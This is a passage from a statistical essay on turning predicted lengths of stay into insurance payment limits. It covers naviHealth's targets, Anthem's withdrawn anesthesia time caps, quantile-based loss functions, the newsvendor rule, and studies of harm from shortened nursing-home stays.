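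A limit at the mean, 25.6 days, leaves 7.0 unmet days per admission, and patients who go home earlier leave 7.0 unused days per admission. The two are equal for any distribution because the total distance above the mean equals the total distance below it. This is why a budget based on the mean comes out about right.

When the mean is a limit, the insurer saves the days that shorter stays leave unused and doesn't pay for the days patients need beyond the limit. It pays for 18.6 days per admission, 27 percent fewer than patients need on average, so the mean is no longer accurate even for budgeting.

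The balance also requires a lot of patients, which is the trouble with naviHealth's target of keeping each case manager's total within 1 percent of the projected days. In the running example, the standard deviation of one patient's needed stay is about 20 days, or 80 percent of the mean:

√(e^(0.7²) − 1) ≈ 0.795

For n unrelated patients, chance variation in their total stay is 0.795/√n of that total. For the 27 patients on one case manager's list, that is 0.795/5.2, or about 15 percent. Together they would need about 690 days, give or take 106, and the target is 7 days more than projected.

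Even if the tool gives the exact mean for every patient and nobody stays longer than necessary, the case manager would miss the target about 44 percent of the time, purely because of which patients happened to be on the list. If the tool reports medians instead, the projected total is 540 days, but the patients need 28 percent more on average. Without cutting anyone's care short, the manager would then meet the target less than one time in ten.

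Chance variation in the total falls to 1 percent only when about 6,300 patients, or (0.795/0.01)², are counted together. A case manager who always has 27 nursing-home patients, with each replaced on leaving, would see roughly 390 a year and take 16 years to reach 6,300. Over a single year, chance would still move the total by about 4 percent. These figures are only a guide because real caseloads mix patients with different conditions, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the wide spread in the example. With the better model's log standard deviation of 0.35, chance moves the total for 27 patients by 7 percent, and reaching 1 percent takes 1,300 patients.

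A 1 percent target is statistically reasonable for the company as a whole, and naviHealth says it based the target on company-wide data. Across 100,000 stays, chance would move the total by about a quarter of 1 percent, so a larger gap would mean that the projections were off or that practice had changed. But Ross and Herman also found the target in one case manager's goals, and in a typical month a single manager could miss it because two patients recovered slowly from strokes.

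### Anthem's time limits for anesthesia

Another insurer tried to turn a typical duration into a limit, this time in minutes. On November 1, 2024, Anthem Blue Cross Blue Shield plans in Connecticut, New York and Missouri announced that they would start checking anesthesia claims against Medicare's "physician work time" values on February 1, 2025, according to Becker's *Anthem BCBS issues anesthesia reimbursement time limit, leaders brace for cuts* (2024). The count would include the minutes before and after an operation as well as during it. Anthem exempted maternity care and patients under 22. It seems to have sent a similar notice in Colorado, to take effect in March, according to Michigan Public's *Anthem reverses plans to put time limits on anesthesia coverage* (2024).

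Accounts differ on what would have happened to a claim that exceeded the time limit. Anson, in *Anthem Blue Cross Blue Shield Under Fire for Limits in Anesthesia Coverage*, quotes a notice to New York providers under which such claims "will be denied." Michigan Public quotes a note, also to New York providers, under which Anthem would "only pay up to the CMS established amount." For a 150-minute case with a 120-minute allowance, Anthem would pay nothing under the first version and pay for 120 minutes under the second. Anthem has since replaced the text of its original notice, *Anesthesia billed time units* (2024), with a retraction.

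Either way, an anesthesiologist who needed more time than the standard allowed would have had to use Anthem's claim dispute process to get the rest of the money, according to the industry news outlet Healthcare Brew. The work times would have been limits on payment, because Anthem would have stopped paying at the set number of minutes unless the provider proved that the extra time was necessary.

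Anthem described the plan as a safeguard against overbilling, which is a real concern because part of the payment for anesthesia depends on the minutes the anesthesiologist reports. Robert Berenson, a physician and health policy researcher at the Urban Institute, told Healthcare Brew that he understood why an insurer would want some limit. But he said Medicare's times are guidance, and a cap would penalize honest doctors as much as those gaming the system. A CMS spokesperson told the outlet that Medicare generally pays for anesthesia without specific time limits.

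The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Message from the ASA President* (2024) called the Medicare times "unreliable and unvalidated." Its president said the patients affected would be those whose operations were difficult or had complications, which places them in the right tail. The society's members also stood to lose income. Another critic told Healio (2024) that each anesthesia code may cover dozens or hundreds of different operations, which take different amounts of time. As with a model that has too few inputs, one figure for the whole code would be too short for nearly every long operation in it and too long for the short ones.

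People also disagreed about who would pay for the extra minutes. The anesthesiologists' society warned that patients could be billed hundreds or thousands of dollars. Berenson thought the cost would probably fall on the anesthesiologist or the hospital. There is less doubt about nursing homes, because Frances Walter and Dolores Millam were billed themselves.

The plan drew little public attention for a month, then a lot in the first week of December. Connecticut's comptroller announced on December 4 that Anthem had dropped it in his state, and the company withdrew it everywhere the next day. Anthem's *Update to anesthesia billed time units policy* (2024) blamed "widespread misinformation" and said that the company would have paid for any medically necessary anesthesia. It added that providers who went outside clinical guidelines could have sent in medical records to support their claims.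 Since Anthem never applied the limit, nobody knows how many claims would have exceeded it or how many disputes providers would have won.

### Where Medicare's times come from

Medicare's published work times are central estimates based on doctors' survey answers, and they may or may not be the median answers. GAO's *Medicare Physician Payment Rates* (2015), by the auditors who work for Congress, explains that medical specialty societies survey a random sample of their members about how long a service takes and how demanding it is. A committee of the American Medical Association reviews the societies' recommendations and sends its own to CMS, which usually accepts them. GAO refers to a "median survey result" for work values, which combine time and difficulty, but the societies can depart from their survey results and the committee can recommend less than the median. Some critics assumed that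 the work times were medians, in which case about half of all operations would run over them. However, even a median survey answer is a median of opinions about a service, not of the durations of actual cases.

The surveys are small, too. GAO found that the median survey for the 2015 payment year had 52 responses and a response rate of 2.2 percent.

Researchers have repeatedly checked these times against operating room records and mostly found the official figures too long. McCall, Cromwell and Braun (2006), in *Validation of physician survey estimates of surgical time using operating room logs*, made the first such comparison with objectively recorded times. Braun and McCall (2011), in *Improving the Accuracy of Time in the Medicare Physician Fee Schedule*, describe a large and systematic overstatement in the surveys. In a 2014 comparison published by NIHCM, a health policy foundation, the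 official time was longer than the measured time for 20 of 24 services, and the average overstatement across all 24 was 33 percent.

The most recent check is *Surgical Procedure Time Comparisons* (Reid, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study that used a national surgical registry and times estimated from Medicare anesthesia bills. The two sources generally agreed, and the official times were too long on average. For 2026, CMS cut the work values of about 7,700 services by 2.5 percent, partly because it considers the survey times inflated, according to *Doing more for less*, a paper on surgeons' pay for hernia repair.

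This evidence partly supports Anthem's case. If the official time for a procedure is a third longer than the true median, fewer than half of operations will exceed it, and the exact share depends on how widely durations vary. With a log standard deviation of 0.35, about one operation in five would run over the limit. With 0.7, which is more plausible for a code that covers many kinds of operation, about one in three would. The surgical comparisons apply only indirectly, because Medicare pays for anesthesia under a different method and Anthem would have counted time outside the operation itself. Even if official times are too long on average, that doesn't help patients whose procedures are among the few with official times that are too short.

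### Hospital benchmarks that are meant for planning

Hospitals have long used a central estimate of length of stay without using it as a payment limit for each patient. The usual estimate is the geometric mean, which Medicare publishes for each diagnosis-related group, the category that determines its payment to a hospital for an admission. The geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the stays, converted back into days, which reduces the influence of very long stays. In a lognormal distribution it equals the median, so in the running example it is 20 days.

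Epic, an electronic medical records company, offers an alternative based on the median stay of similar patients in its Cosmos database. Katz (2026), in *Cosmos Median Length of Stay (CMLOS)*, describes how the Providence hospital system uses it. The estimate accounts for the patient's characteristics, main problem, source of admission and time in intensive care. It is available at admission and can change as the patient's condition does, whereas the geometric mean depends on billing codes that staff often assign later. Katz reports that the two measures performed comparably in Providence's internal analyses, and that Epic's figure is not meant to replace clinical judgment. Providence keeps the geometric mean for financial analysis.

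Staff can use the median to set an expected discharge date and to list patients who are approaching or past it. They might then chase a delayed scan or order a walker, and a wrong estimate wastes some effort. About half of all patients should stay past an accurate median, so being on the list is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. A hospital looking for unusually long stays would do better to flag patients who pass the 0.9 quantile, and use the median to decide when to start arranging the ride home.

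## Choosing the quantile from the costs of the two errors

A hospital that arranges the ride home around day 20 but looks for problems only after day 49 takes two figures from the same distribution, because a mistake has different consequences in each case. A loss function makes that judgment explicit by assigning a penalty to every pair of predicted and actual durations. The best single prediction is the one with the lowest average penalty, so anyone who reports a single figure has chosen a loss function, even if they don't state it.

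### The estimate that each loss produces

The simplest loss is absolute error, the number of days by which a prediction is too short or too long. Suppose we raise the prediction for the running example from 15 days to 16. It is now a day closer for the 66 percent of patients who need longer and a day further off for the other 34 percent, so the average error falls. Raising the prediction further keeps reducing the average error until the two groups are equal, at the median of 20 days.

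Squared error multiplies each miss by itself, so a 30-day miss counts nine times as much as a 10-day miss. Long stays therefore pull the best prediction up to the mean, 25.6 days. Ordinary regression minimizes squared error, so it estimates an average.

Pinball loss penalizes under-prediction and over-prediction at different rates. If each day of under-prediction adds four points to the loss and each day of over-prediction adds one, the best prediction is the 0.8 quantile. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) traces the idea back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1888. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended it from a single group to a linear model with many inputs, so that each patient can have their own 0.9 quantile. About nine in ten of the cases used to fit a 0.9 quantile model fall below its predictions.

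The choice of loss also determines which model looks best. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily prices of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. A statistician who knew how the prices arose predicted the true mean every day, an optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The statistician won on squared error, but the pessimist narrowly beat her on absolute error, and the optimist won when Gneiting divided each miss by the forecast. She lost on those two scores because the mean is not the best forecast under either of them.

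Absolute percentage error, a common score, is particularly bad for lengths of stay because it favors short predictions. It divides the error by the actual duration, so predicting 20 days for a patient who stays 5 is a 300 percent error, while predicting 5 days for a patient who stays 20 is a 75 percent error. In the running example, the prediction with the lowest average percentage error is 12 days. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting compiled, between 44 and 52 percent of respondents used this score.

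| Loss | Best single figure | Running example | Patients who need longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute percentage error | A median that gives short stays extra weight | 12 days | 76% |
| Absolute error | Median | 20 days | 50% |
| Squared error | Mean | 25.6 days | 36% |
| Pinball loss, 4 to 1 | 0.8 quantile | 36 days | 20% |
| Pinball loss, 9 to 1 | 0.9 quantile | 49 days | 10% |

A plan that buys the model with the lowest percentage error could therefore get predictions that are too short for three in four patients, even if the vendor is honest. naviHealth has not published the loss function its developers used.

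An outsider can sometimes infer from past forecasts and outcomes whether a forecaster has been reporting means, medians or some other quantity. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2015) develops a method for this and applies it to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth and to rainfall forecasts for London. A crude version for length of stay would be to count the patients who needed longer than predicted. In the running example, that would be half of patients if the tool reports medians and 36 percent if it reports means. The method can't recover the loss function itself, because many loss functions lead to the same forecast. It also needs outcomes that the forecast did not influence, and naviHealth's length-of-stay target may influence how long patients stay.

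### From two costs to a quantile

Suppose a payer has to fix one number of days, L, for everyone in the group. Each day by which L falls short of a patient's needed stay, T, costs c_u, and each day by which it exceeds the needed stay costs c_o. The loss for one patient is

c_u × max(T − L, 0) + c_o × max(L − T, 0)

This is pinball loss with the two costs as its rates. To find the best L, start low and consider adding one day. If the patient still needs care after day L, which has probability P(T > L), the extra day saves c_u. If the patient has already recovered, the extra day wastes c_o. Adding the day is worthwhile as long as

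c_u × P(T > L) > c_o × P(T ≤ L)

Every added day makes the left side smaller and the right side larger, since fewer patients still need care. The payer should stop where the two sides are equal. Replacing P(T > L) with 1 − P(T ≤ L) and rearranging gives

P(T ≤ L) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The best fixed figure is thus the quantile at c_u/(c_u + c_o), which depends only on the ratio of the costs. If an unmet day costs four times as much as an unneeded one, the best figure is the 0.8 quantile, which is 36 days in the running example. Taking the cost of an unneeded day as 1, adding a day to a 20-day figure would save an average of 4 × 0.5 = 2 and waste 0.5, so 20 days is too low. At 36 days, another day would save 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and waste the same amount. A cost ratio of 1 gives 20 days, and a ratio of 9 gives 49.

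The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the relative weight of the two errors that a given limit implies. A payer who sets the limit at the mean, 25.6 days, treats an unmet day as 1.75 times as bad as an unneeded one. With the better model from the previous section, whose log standard deviation is 0.35, a limit at the mean implies a ratio of only 1.3. The ratio falls because the distribution is less skewed, which is a poor reason to value patients' days differently when unmet days are as harmful as before.

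Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) calls the target share by its standard name, the critical fractile. *Integrated Framework for Long-term Elective Surgery Management under Uncertainty* (2026) applies the rule to the last operation of a session. The model sets a time budget by balancing unused time against overtime, and the team cancels the operation if less time than that remains. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) cites work on health care staffing that arrived at fractiles of about 0.76, 0.73 and 0.67. All three are above the median and correspond to shortages costing two to three times as much as surpluses.

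### Patients who recover early go home early

A limit on nursing-home payment is a ceiling, so the plan pays nothing for the days left unused by patients who go home early, whereas unsold newspapers and empty operating rooms are waste. Raising the ceiling costs only the unneeded days that patients stay because of it.

Let w be the share of allowed but unneeded days that patients actually stay. For a recovered patient, an extra day on the limit then wastes w × c_o on average instead of c_o, so the best quantile becomes c_u/(c_u + w × c_o). With a cost ratio of 4, the best limit in the running example is day 36 if patients use every allowed day, day 60 if they use a quarter of the unneeded days, and day 79 if they use a tenth. If they use less than about 4 percent, the best limit is past day 100, when Medicare's benefit has run out. If a higher limit leads to no unneeded days, raising it always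 helps, and the payer has no reason to set a fixed limit.

The case for a limit therefore depends on the size of w. Insurers have reason to think w isn't zero, because facilities profit from each day and discharges spike at days 20 and 100. But insurers can't estimate w from the spikes, which don't show how many of the patients discharged on those days had recovered earlier. Under the rule, if patients would use one unneeded day in ten, an insurer defending the median as the best limit has to believe that an unmet day does a tenth as much damage as an unneeded one.

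### When harm doesn't grow day by day

Pinball loss gives the tenth unmet day the same penalty as the first, but the harm to a patient may not be the same for each day. The next section covers the evidence on how much harm short stays do. The mathematics comes first because how harm changes with the number of unmet days determines what a model has to output.

Suppose the first unmet day does as much harm as one unneeded day, the second as much as two, and so on. With w at 1, the best limit in the running example is then about day 70. The cost ratio alone no longer determines the best limit. It also depends on the average number of unmet days at each possible limit, and therefore on how long the longest stays are. Two groups of patients could have the same 0.9 quantile of 49 days and still need different limits if the slowest patients take 60 days in one group and 150 in the other.

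The harm from an early discharge can also be the same however early it is. A woman who can't yet get from her bed to the toilet may fall on her first night at home, whether she is one day short of recovery or ten. If every unsafe discharge does the same harm, an extra day helps only the patients who will finish recovering during that day, so the best limit depends on how many of them there are. In the running example, the best limit is day 36 if an unsafe discharge does as much harm as about 72 unneeded days, and day 49 if it does as much as about 176.

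Gneiting describes a loss with jumps that Henderson, Jones and Stare proposed for predicting survival. It treats a predicted lifetime as accurate if the patient lives between half and twice as long, and counts every other miss equally. In the running example, the best prediction under this loss is 20 days, since the range from 10 to 40 days holds more patients than any other range whose upper end is four times its lower end. The loss penalizes a needed stay of 41 days as much as one of 100, which may suit a doctor counseling a family but is a poor basis for a payment limit.

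A model that reports only a mean, or only a 0.9 quantile, can't support these calculations. Schmidt and colleagues point out that if a model reports the whole distribution of possible stays, standard methods can find the best decision for whatever loss the user chooses.

### Whose costs count

An unneeded day costs the plan the facility's daily rate and may cost the patient a copayment. It also keeps the patient in an institution when they could be at home. Part of the daily rate is a transfer, though. When freestanding facilities make a 24 percent margin on traditional Medicare's payments, they keep $24 of every $100 instead of spending it on care. MedPAC's *Report to the Congress* (2026) recommends that Congress cut the base rates by 4 percent for 2027, which would reduce what Medicare pays for an unneeded day without changing what the day costs to provide.

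An unmet day harms more people. The patient loses care or pays for it, and relatives may have to take time off work. Facilities spend staff time on extension requests and appeals and have trouble collecting unpaid bills, according to interviews summarized in *MedPAC June Report* by AHCA/NCAL, the nursing-home industry's trade association. If the patient returns to hospital, the plan pays for the stay, so some of the harm reaches the insurer. According to the same summary, MedPAC found no meaningful link between growth in Medicare Advantage and facilities' overall profit margins.

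The choice of quantile depends on whose costs the party setting the limit counts. Suppose a plan pays $500 a day and patients would use half of any unneeded days, so an extra day on the limit wastes $250 on average for a recovered patient. Suppose also that each unmet day does $1,500 of damage, of which the plan bears only $600, through readmissions and appeals. Preventing an unmet day means paying for it, so c_u is the damage minus $500.

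| Costs counted | c_u | Expected waste | Quantile | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan's own | $100 | $250 | 0.29 | Day 13 |
| Everyone's | $1,000 | $250 | 0.80 | Day 36 |

These amounts are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. The plan and the public could use the same perfectly accurate model and still set limits 23 days apart. If the plan bore less than $500 of the damage, it would minimize its own costs by paying for no days at all. Medicare's rules, the appeals process and members' freedom to switch plans all push the plan to cover more days.

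There is some evidence that plans' costs diverge from other people's. MedPAC (2026) preliminarily estimated that Medicare Advantage members stayed in hospital 11.2 percent longer than comparable patients in traditional Medicare, and 19.6 percent longer if they were going on to a skilled nursing facility. Plans generally pay hospitals by the stay and charge members by the day, so hospitals and patients bear the cost of extra days. The estimates don't establish why the stays were longer. Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*, which summarizes MedPAC's work, says plans have an incentive to favor longer hospital stays that avoid the nursing home.

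The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that CVS's savings from refusing prior authorization "vastly exceeded" its savings from automated approvals. The savings from refusals came from denying admission, not from ending stays early, so they are evidence of the plans' incentives but not of any particular limit. In a July 2026 letter to CVS, the subcommittee (2026) noted that the company and other large insurers say they have since been reducing the burden of prior authorization.

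### What one hospital's reservations implied

If nobody states a cost ratio, a researcher can try to infer it from decisions. *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model* (Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla, 2008) did this for 258 heart operations at a large US teaching hospital in 2003, for which the hospital had reserved operating-room time in advance. If the reservation was too long, the room sat idle, and if it was too short, the operation overran. Unlike nursing-home stays, the operations continued until they were finished, so the records show how long each patient needed.

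The hospital reserved an average of 338 minutes for operations that took an average of 367. About 60 percent of operations with a single procedure overran, as did 75 percent of those with several.

The researchers fitted a distribution for each operation's duration using information available to schedulers beforehand, such as the type of procedure, the number of arteries to bypass, the surgeon and the patient's risk class. They then found the quantile at which the reserved time fell and used the newsvendor rule in reverse to infer the relative costs of idle and overrun time. For example, a reservation at the 0.36 quantile implies that an idle minute costs 1.8 times as much as an overrun minute.

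One version of the model treated unexplained variation as costs that only the schedulers could see, and the other treated it as random error by the schedulers. The median ratio of idle cost to overrun cost was 1.79 in the first version and 1.56 in the second. These ratios put the typical reservation at the 0.36 and 0.39 quantiles respectively, both below the median. The implied ratio was higher for operations with several procedures and lower for emergencies.

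Taken at face value, the result means that the hospital cared more about an empty operating room than about keeping surgeons and nurses late. Olivares and colleagues doubted this, because earlier studies had put the cost of overtime well above that of idle time. The forecasts may instead have been too short, either because surgeons were overconfident about complicated operations or because they lowered their estimates to fit a case into the schedule. Emergencies overran less often than other operations, 54 percent against 64 percent, perhaps because surgeons have less reason to lower an estimate when the patient's condition already gets them the room.

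The data could not separate the two explanations, so the researchers used assumptions from other studies. Assuming that forecasts ran 20 percent too short lowered the implied cost ratio to about 0.5, which corresponds to a target at the 0.67 quantile. When they instead assumed that an overrun minute costs 75 percent more than an idle one, they estimated that the forecasts were about 15 percent too short. The hospital's apparent priorities reversed even though the reservations were the same in every version.

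The study covers one service at one hospital and warns against applying its estimated costs elsewhere. The same difficulty would arise with an insurer. A plan that stops paying at day 15 in the running example acts as though an unmet day costs about half as much as an unneeded one. It may have that priority, or it may mistake 15 days for the median because its database contains many stays that insurers cut short. An auditor would need to see the forecasts, the limits and how long patients needed to stay to tell the difference.

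### When people disagree about the ratio

The rule requires a ratio between the harm of an unmet day and the harm of an unneeded one, and a critic could reasonably object that nobody can supply it. An unneeded day costs money, while an unmet day might leave a patient unable to live alone, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Patients, actuaries and taxpayers would give different answers, and Olivares and colleagues say of their own estimates that such cost parameters are "not right or wrong per se." But a payer who sets a limit without naming a ratio still uses one implicitly, and a limit at the median is the best choice only if an unmet day counts as much as an unneeded one.

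One response is to show results for a range of ratios. The table gives the average cost per admission in the running example, measured in unneeded days, if patients use every day the limit allows.

| Limit | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 13.2 | 41.3 | 88.2 |
| Day 36 | 18.8 | 31.1 | 51.8 |
| Day 49 | 28.0 | 34.8 | 46.1 |

Choosing between a ratio of 4 and a ratio of 9 matters little, because the best limit for either one costs only 12 percent more than necessary if the other is correct. The choice matters much more if the ratio might be 1. A 20-day limit costs 91 percent more than necessary if the true ratio is 9, and a 49-day limit costs 112 percent more than necessary if it is 1. A 36-day limit costs at most 42 percent more than necessary at any of these three ratios. If patients would leave when they recover, the best limit for each ratio is later.

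A similar method can compare two models when people disagree about the ratio. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) plot each model's average penalty at every possible decision threshold, in a Murphy diagram. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient will still need care next week, the threshold corresponds to the ratio of the cost of acting to the loss from not acting. If one model has the lower penalty at every threshold, people with different values can agree to use it.

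Another response is to skip the costs and fix a tolerated overrun rate. Gneiting argues that a forecaster needs only the loss or the name of the figure to report, such as a particular quantile. A regulator could therefore require that no more than one patient in ten need longer than the limit, without putting a price on anyone's recovery. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) relates the level of the quantile to the relative costs of predicting too low and too high, so the one-in-ten requirement still implies that predicting too low is nine times as costly as predicting too high. But patients and members of Congress can argue about "one in ten" more easily than about c_u.

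Capping the overrun rate at one patient in ten doesn't limit how many days of needed care those patients go without. In the running example, they go without 22.6 days on average when the cut-off is day 49. To protect these patients, a regulator would also have to cap unmet days, or require the plan to keep paying past the cut-off for anyone who still needs care.

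## Measuring the harm of stopping care too early

The cost ratio and a cap on unmet days both depend on what a missing day of care does to a patient. A randomized trial would measure this best, by stopping payment on a fixed day for some patients and continuing it for others until a clinician finds that the need has ended. According to *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare* (Huckfeldt, Shier and colleagues, 2024), researchers haven't run a large trial even of where patients should recover.

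The next best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which something unrelated to patients' health, such as a billing rule, shortens some stays but not others. Comparisons between people in different insurance plans are weaker, because healthier people may choose one kind of plan. Appeals are weaker still, because most patients never file one, and an appeal shows only whether a reviewer changed the decision.

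### Patients who leave when the copayment starts

Traditional Medicare's copayment begins on day 21 of a nursing home stay and prompts some patients to leave for reasons unrelated to their recovery. Brian McGarry, David Grabowski, Lin Ding and J. Michael McWilliams used this copayment to study early discharge in a 2021 Health Affairs paper. They followed patients from day 15 to day 28 in nearly 1.5 million stays from 2007 to 2015, according to McKnight's Long-Term Care News, a trade publication for nursing homes.

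They found little harm. Deaths decreased slightly among patients who left earlier, and the increases in falls and readmissions were small enough to be due to chance. Going home a week sooner made no difference to rehospitalization by day 28 for 98 percent of these patients. Almost all of them went home, and about 30 percent of the people discharged on day 20 received no further services there. McGarry said in Home Health Care News' *Shorter SNF Stays Could Mean More Room for Home-Based Care* (2021) that these discharges mostly came late. McWilliams estimated that about a tenth of nursing-home patients could safely go home a week earlier.

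This is the best evidence that facilities keep some patients after they have recovered. It also means that w, the share of allowed but unneeded days that patients stay, is above zero. An insurer could not justify any limit if w were zero.

The study's follow-up ended about a week after the day-20 discharges, too soon to learn whether patients regained the ability to climb stairs. The 98 percent is also a net figure. If going home early spared some patients an infection that would have sent them back to hospital, it could have harmed more than 2 percent of the others without changing that figure.

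Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2019) studied the same copayment in *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities* and reached the opposite conclusion. Medicare allows 20 free days per benefit period, which ends once the patient has gone 60 days without hospital or skilled nursing care. A patient who used 12 free days in an earlier stay has eight left on returning to a facility. The researchers analyzed 291,134 such admissions from 2012 to 2016. They predicted each patient's length of stay from the number of days already used, reasoning that this number affects the bill but not the patient's health. Each extra day in the facility lowered readmissions within 30 days of leaving hospital by 1.5 percentage points, and readmissions within 30 days of leaving the facility by 0.9 points.

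That reasoning has a weak point, because people who have already used free days have recently been ill. In this sample, 29 percent returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 14 percent of all nursing-home admissions. The researchers adjusted for recorded illnesses and past spending, and the result held when they split patients by number of illnesses. But they included only patients who left by day 40 of the benefit period. A patient who arrived on day 30 was included only if the stay lasted about 10 days or less, and one common reason for a short stay is a return to hospital. This selection could produce part of the association even if short stays did no harm.

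A later research summary from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, puts the benefit much lower, at 0.1 to 0.15 points per extra day. For each of the three results, the table shows how many extra nursing-home days would prevent one readmission and what those days would cost at $591 each. That price is Werner and colleagues' estimate of what Medicare paid the facility for one more day.

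| Source | Fall in readmissions per extra day | Days to prevent one readmission | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues | 1.5 points | 67 | $39,000 |
| McGarry and colleagues | 0.3 points at most | 350 or more | $207,000 or more |
| Penn LDI | 0.1 to 0.15 points | 670 to 1,000 | $394,000 to $591,000 |

The McGarry row assumes that the remaining 2 percent all went back to hospital because they left seven days early. Under the two lower estimates, a payer counting only readmissions would have little reason to fund the extra days. The calculation leaves out lost independence and the work that falls on relatives, which neither copayment study measured.

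*First-dollar cost-sharing for skilled nursing facility care in medicare advantage plans* provides another natural experiment. It compares seven plans that began charging $25 to $150 from the first day of a stay with seven similar plans that did not. Members of the first group used 87 fewer nursing-home days per 100 hospitalized people, and their hospital days did not change significantly. Most of that gap arose because use rose in the comparison plans, so the result depends on whether use would have risen similarly in the first group without the charges.

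Simple comparisons by length of stay tend to make short stays look much worse. In a New York University study of more than 67,000 nursing-home stays by heart-failure patients, those who left after two days were four times as likely to return to hospital as those who stayed longer, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Competing Incentives* (2019). Patients who leave after two days differ from the rest in many ways, including why they left. The result is a reason to watch them closely, but it is a poor estimate of how another day of care would have affected them.

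### Medicare Advantage against traditional Medicare

Medicare Advantage plans routinely shorten stays, so their members' health offers a larger test of whether stopping care early does harm. The results are hard to interpret because members tend to be healthier than other people of the same age and sex, and some switch to traditional Medicare when they fall ill. Plans also have a financial reason to record more diagnoses, which makes their members look sicker in the records. A researcher who adjusts for recorded diagnoses can therefore credit the plan for outcomes that its members would have had anyway.

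Huckfeldt and colleagues avoided much of this problem by studying a change in Ohio's retiree benefits. In 2015 the state's public retirees had to get their health benefits through a Humana Medicare Advantage plan. In 2016 the state replaced the plan with an allowance for buying their own insurance, and about three quarters moved to traditional Medicare. The researchers compared the retirees' hospitalizations for stroke and hip fracture before and after the change with those of other Humana members in Ohio and of public retirees in Kentucky, 4,613 in all.

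After the switch, the share of Ohio patients who went to a rehabilitation hospital rose 9.7 percentage points, from 5 percent. Readmissions and deaths within 30 days did not change significantly, and patients spent 1.6 fewer days at home in their first month than expected from the change among other Humana members. So the more generous program led to more intensive care with no measurable short-term benefit.

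The estimates are imprecise. For readmissions, which started at 12.1 percent, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.1 points to a rise of 4.9. Traditional Medicare could have reduced readmissions by a quarter or raised them by 40 percent without the study detecting the change. The study also mainly tested the effect of where patients recovered, not how long they stayed in nursing homes, and the researchers had no measure of whether patients could walk or wash afterwards.

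Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, used far more data and measured length of stay more directly. They started from 7.3 million patients hospitalized in 2015 or 2021, used matching to identify people who probably joined Medicare Advantage because it had grown, and compared how outcomes changed between the two years. Nursing-home stays fell by 6.3 days more in the Medicare Advantage group, from a base of 35.5 days. Readmissions within 100 days fell by 1.5 percentage points more and deaths by 0.3 percentage points more. Among nursing-home patients, the share who became more independent in daily activities rose by 2.7 percentage points more.

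The plans did as well or better on all of those outcomes with about 18 percent fewer days. This result is evidence against the claim that shorter stays are generally dangerous.

Selection could explain some of it. In the Medicare Advantage group, 44 percent of the matched patients in 2015 also had Medicaid, compared with 21 percent in 2021, and the share who were white rose from 38 to 72 percent. Roy and colleagues adjusted for both, but a group whose makeup changes that much may improve for reasons unrelated to its insurance. They also excluded anyone who had been in a hospital or nursing home, or received home health care, in the previous 100 days, and caution that the findings may not apply to high-need patients.

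Other comparisons mostly agree with theirs on average outcomes. *Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes* (Kumar, Rahman and colleagues, 2018) found that Medicare Advantage patients with hip fractures stayed 5.1 fewer days than similar patients in the same facilities and had fewer readmissions. Werner and colleagues suspect that both differences arise because Medicare Advantage members are healthier. *Medicare Advantage enrollment and outcomes of post-acute nursing home care* compares counties by their growth in Medicare Advantage from 2012 to 2019, rather than comparing individuals. Among patients with dementia, that growth brought a modest rise in successful discharges and no other clear change.

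The evidence on function conflicts. Prusynski, D'Alonzo and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes*, compared about 285,000 home health patients and found that Medicare Advantage members had fewer visits and were less likely to improve in self-care and mobility. But Roy and colleagues found that home health patients improved more often in Medicare Advantage. The two teams used different samples and methods, and neither followed patients long enough to learn who was still independent a year later.

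### The patients an average can hide

These studies give good reason to believe that many nursing-home stays in traditional Medicare are longer than necessary, and that an insurer can shorten the average stay by several days without raising average readmissions or deaths. But a plan that stops payment for one person on a given date needs to know what happens to the people who still need care on that date, which these averages don't show.

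When the daily copayment begins, families weigh it against how well the patient would manage at home, and patients who would manage easily leave first. In the Home Health Care News article, McGarry described the patients who left as "disproportionately healthy." This sorting by need is imperfect because some patients leave when they can't pay. Penn LDI's *What's Happening at Skilled Nursing Facilities on Day 20?* links the copayment to high discharge rates among vulnerable patients. But a limit ends payment for everyone still there regardless of need, including the woman whom staff are moving with a mechanical lift.

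The amounts of care differ too. If a tenth of patients can safely go home a week early, discharging them then shortens the average stay by 0.7 days. In the running example, a limit at the median removes an average of 9.4 needed days per admission. McGarry's finding can't justify a cut about 13 times as large that falls on different people.

An average can also hide a large harm to a small group. Suppose that ending payment early raises the risk of readmission by 20 points for the one patient in ten with the longest recovery and changes nothing for the others. The average rises by 2 points. If the other nine benefit from going home sooner and their risk falls by about 2.2 points each, the average doesn't change. The 1.5-point improvement in Roy's study could also include a 20-point increase for one patient in 20, if the risk fell by about 2.6 points for everyone else. Nobody has shown that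 this is happening, but the average would be the same either way.

Small samples make the problem worse. With a readmission rate of 25 percent, a study would need about 7,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 27 percent. The Ohio study had fewer than 5,000 patients in total. If researchers could identify the one in ten patients whose risk rose from 25 to 45 percent, they would need only about 85 in each group.

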